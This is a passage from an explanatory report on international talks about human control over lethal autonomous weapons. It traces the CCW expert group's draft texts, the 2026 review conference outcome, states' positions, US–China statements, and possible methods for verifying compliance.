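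Schwarz's question is much harder to answer than a legal one because nobody can observe how violent the same years would have been without the technology. A country that gives up such weapons might also invite an attack by one that keeps them, and Ukraine's defenders have good reason to want autonomous drones. But ministers make such guesses whenever they buy a weapon to deter an enemy, and legislatures could require them to write the guesses down. In a proposal to buy targeting software, the ministry could state how many more attacks it expects the software to make possible, and against whom. A few years later, legislators could compare that forecast with the number of strikes and ask the minister to explain any difference.

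## What states have agreed on human control

A parliament can question its own government about autonomous weapons but not another state's, so only an agreement between states could bind both. Treaties cover a few autonomous weapons, such as mines, but none regulates autonomous weapons as a class or mentions human control over them. *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a briefing by the German parliament's research service, notes that these weapons also have no binding legal definition and are not unlawful in themselves.

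The general rules of war still apply, and they place duties on states and people, not on machines. Where no treaty covers a case, the Martens clause keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Critics of autonomous weapons often cite this clause, but lawyers disagree about whether it alone can forbid a weapon.

Someone must therefore be able to make the judgments the law requires. The law does not specify how much that person must know, how long before the attack they may decide, or whether they must be able to stop it.

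### The experts' draft text

States have discussed these gaps since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. It restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, such as the 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

In 2023 states told a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The experts were to work out what the rules might contain and leave open whether the rules would be binding.

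The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising a draft. The 18 December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law.

"Context-appropriate" control could include control that people exercise before a weapon selects and attacks a target. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, In den Bosch had asked delegations whether the law always requires direct control during selection and attack, or whether people can sometimes exercise control earlier. Under the second reading, a commander could comply by setting tight limits on a drone before launch, even if nobody could contact it afterwards.

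| Stage | Main duties in the December 2025 draft | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Review the weapon's legality, and review changes that significantly affect targeting; test it realistically; train its users; reduce bias in data and automation bias | How much testing is enough, and which changes are significant |
| During use | Have a person assess the legal obligations; limit targets, area, duration and number of attacks; prevent the system from significantly changing its mission by itself; be able to deactivate it in time, or build in self-destruction or a similar mechanism | How tight the limits must be |
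| After use | Investigate and report possible violations, and respond to them; hold individuals accountable | Whether anyone outside the force takes part, since the draft asks only for "internal mechanisms" |

The draft uses "should" for most duties before and during use, but "must" for the duty to investigate. It does not explicitly require a force to recalibrate a weapon after it causes harm, although "appropriate action" in response to an incident could include recalibration.

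### What changed in September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after late changes that Human Rights Watch attributes to states including Russia and the United States. The changes removed references to ethical considerations, design and development, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. They also narrowed the scope from international law in general to the law of war.

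The law already forbids indiscriminate weapons, so no state gained a right to use an unreliable one. But governments lost an agreed list of qualities that they could have asked one another to demonstrate. At a preparatory meeting a week later, France also named several issues that were missing or needed more work, including reviews of modified weapons and limits on a system changing its own mission parameters, according to a machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. These two issues matter for recalibration because a force that corrects a weapon has to know that the correction is sound and that the weapon will not undo it.

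The word order may also have changed. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the group on 1 September, Bonnie Docherty urged delegates to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". Turkey and the United States afterwards described the text as referring to "control and human judgment". A government could read that phrase as allowing control by software as long as a person has exercised some judgment. Human Rights Watch nevertheless reads the report as affirming that the law requires both human control and human judgment.

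The group also agreed to describe these weapons as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In den Bosch stated for the record that whether a weapon fits this description depends on what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended. Like the Pentagon's directive, he also distinguished between a particular formation that people have chosen and a class of targets from which the system chooses.

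In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari argues that "operating together" may cover much more than "functionally integrated", the wording in earlier drafts. The earlier wording would leave out a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. Under the new wording, a distant sensor or analysis program might count as part of a weapon because it could contribute to an attack, and might then need a legal review. But In den Bosch said the meaning had not changed.

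Sari's broader reading would help oversight, since an error in a database can be as deadly as a fault in a missile. But it would probably not cover software such as Maven when officers approve each strike, because a person then intervenes. The rules under discussion would therefore have done little to protect the school in Minab.

### The November review conference

The convention's parties met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. Support for negotiations had grown from the 42 countries Brazil spoke for in September 2025 to 76 states a year later. Seventy of the 76 were parties to the convention, or 55 per cent of its members. During the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a higher figure. Jurist describes those 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one, so part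 of the increase may come from looser counting.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal shrank over the week. Løvold's newsletter favours a treaty, but its account of the outcome matches Jurist's.

1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states wanted it within a year.
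2. By Thursday evening, delegates had bracketed the main terms. "Consider and formulate" was now an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" an alternative to "protocol".
3. On Friday afternoon, the text proposed a "framework protocol" that would specify and codify existing law, and add rules "where appropriate".
4. During the night, the protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
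5. At about two in the morning, the wording was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
6. Russia reportedly still objected. By half past three, "prohibitions and restrictions" had gone, and the experts' task was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

The expert group will do this in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only at the end whether the result should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

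A mandate to "elaborate" can still lead to a treaty. The UN's 2024 cybercrime convention came from a committee whose mandate was to elaborate a convention. The mandate here, however, names no legal form. Even under a mandate to negotiate a protocol, Russia and the United States would have been able to block the protocol in 2028. Supporters of a treaty mainly lost the pressure that a deadline and a stated goal would have put on both countries.

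Løvold concludes that willing states will have to negotiate outside the convention. Governments did that with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and produced strong treaties that Russia, China and the United States have not joined. South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned in September against moving them out of the convention. Its concern is reasonable, because a treaty without the main producers would not bind the forces most likely to use these weapons. Such a treaty could still make the weapons harder to sell and to defend in public.

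### Why governments disagree

The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict and those that target people, and to limit the rest. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which a weapon that targets people could be used without a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces, criminals and armed groups would acquire such weapons.

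For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC would allow attacks only on things that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. This would rule out attacks on things like buses, which an army may use to carry troops and then return to civilian service. Earlier drafts included a similar limit, but the July 2026 draft did not. Under the rule, soldiers facing fighters in pickup trucks would have to select each truck themselves. That seems acceptable in a town, but much harder to accept for a small, outnumbered army whose radio links are jammed.

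Russia says existing law is enough. It told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian harm, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. This last point undermines the claim that existing law is enough, because other states can hardly accuse a government of breaking a rule whose content it chooses for itself. Turkey accepts the report on the understanding that it creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. India supports further talks but worries that rules could stigmatise a technology or hold back legitimate research, and stresses that countries face different threats.

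The United States prefers voluntary norms to a treaty, and its own policy requires "appropriate" human judgment. In March 2026 its delegation reportedly opposed the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgment and care" instead. Judgment is easier than control to reconcile with a weapon that nobody can contact after launch, because a commander can exercise it beforehand. But good faith is a matter of honesty, so a commander who sincerely believes that a drone detects bombs, when it detects only digging, has acted in good faith and will still kill farmers. Under a requirement of control, she would also need to be able to influence the result.

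States are closer on human control than their slogans suggest. Italy, which hoped for a more ambitious text, accepts that people may exercise judgment and control "directly or indirectly", and the American delegation praised the adopted paragraphs on judgment and control. States have not settled how tight the limits must be for indirect control to count.

### Statements by the United States and China

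The two countries have also made statements outside the convention. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting, but they signed no agreement.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, November 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. China's account, quoted by Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), contains only the broader statement that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

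The commitment that appears in both governments' written accounts is therefore the narrowest. It concerns a decision that leaders already reserve for themselves, and it does not affect a drone hunting trucks. Bessent's version would cover far more decisions but require little, since an officer who approves a target after 20 seconds would also count as "involved".

### How anyone could check

Arms inspectors have usually counted objects such as missiles and launchers. A drone that waits for an operator's command can look exactly like one that does not, and a software update may turn one into the other. An inspector who watches an officer press "approve" cannot see whether the officer thought about the target.

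The convention has no inspectors, and the ideas raised in the talks are voluntary. The United States suggested that states exchange information on how they apply the law to these weapons, partly to build confidence. These exchanges would show what a government's rules are, but not whether its forces follow them. According to a second United Nations transcript, Turkey said for the record that the report does not require anyone to share source code or training data.

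Inspectors could instead check for conditions that good judgment requires, such as enough time. Suppose a force promises at least 30 minutes of review for each target but strikes 1,000 targets in a day with ten review teams. Even working around the clock, the teams have only about 14 minutes per target. Unless the force can show that it reviewed many of the targets shortly beforehand, it has broken its promise. Inspectors can detect a lack of time this way, but not whether officers used their time well.

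Software can be checked without revealing how it works. A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a whole program, and in practice any alteration to the program changes it. A state could let trusted testers examine one version of a drone's software and record its hash. Inspectors would later compare the hash with those of drones chosen at random from a depot. If a tenth of a large stock ran different software, a sample of 20 would include at least one such drone with a probability of

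1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

The inspectors would have to read each drone's memory directly, since altered software could report the old code. They also could not rule out an update the day after they left.

Some rules are easier to check than others. Investigators who recover the software from a crashed drone may find that it was set to recognise people, which would be strong evidence that its users had broken a ban on targeting them. They can also learn from wreckage that a drone had no radio link, as in Zaporizhzhia, but not whether the commander had recent information about the area or understood how the drone fails.

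The best measure of human judgment is probably the share of planted errors that officers catch. Few governments would show that figure to a rival, who could use it to learn which false targets get through. Allies might share it, since each has an interest in the quality of the targets its partners propose.

After a disputed strike, investigators would need the approval records. A force could publish a hash of each day's records without revealing their contents, and give the records to an independent body if someone alleged a violation. The hash would prove that nobody had altered the records since it was published, but not that they were complete or accurate. The December 2025 draft did not include such a measure. Without such records, outsiders cannot tell how long anyone looked at the file on the Minab school.
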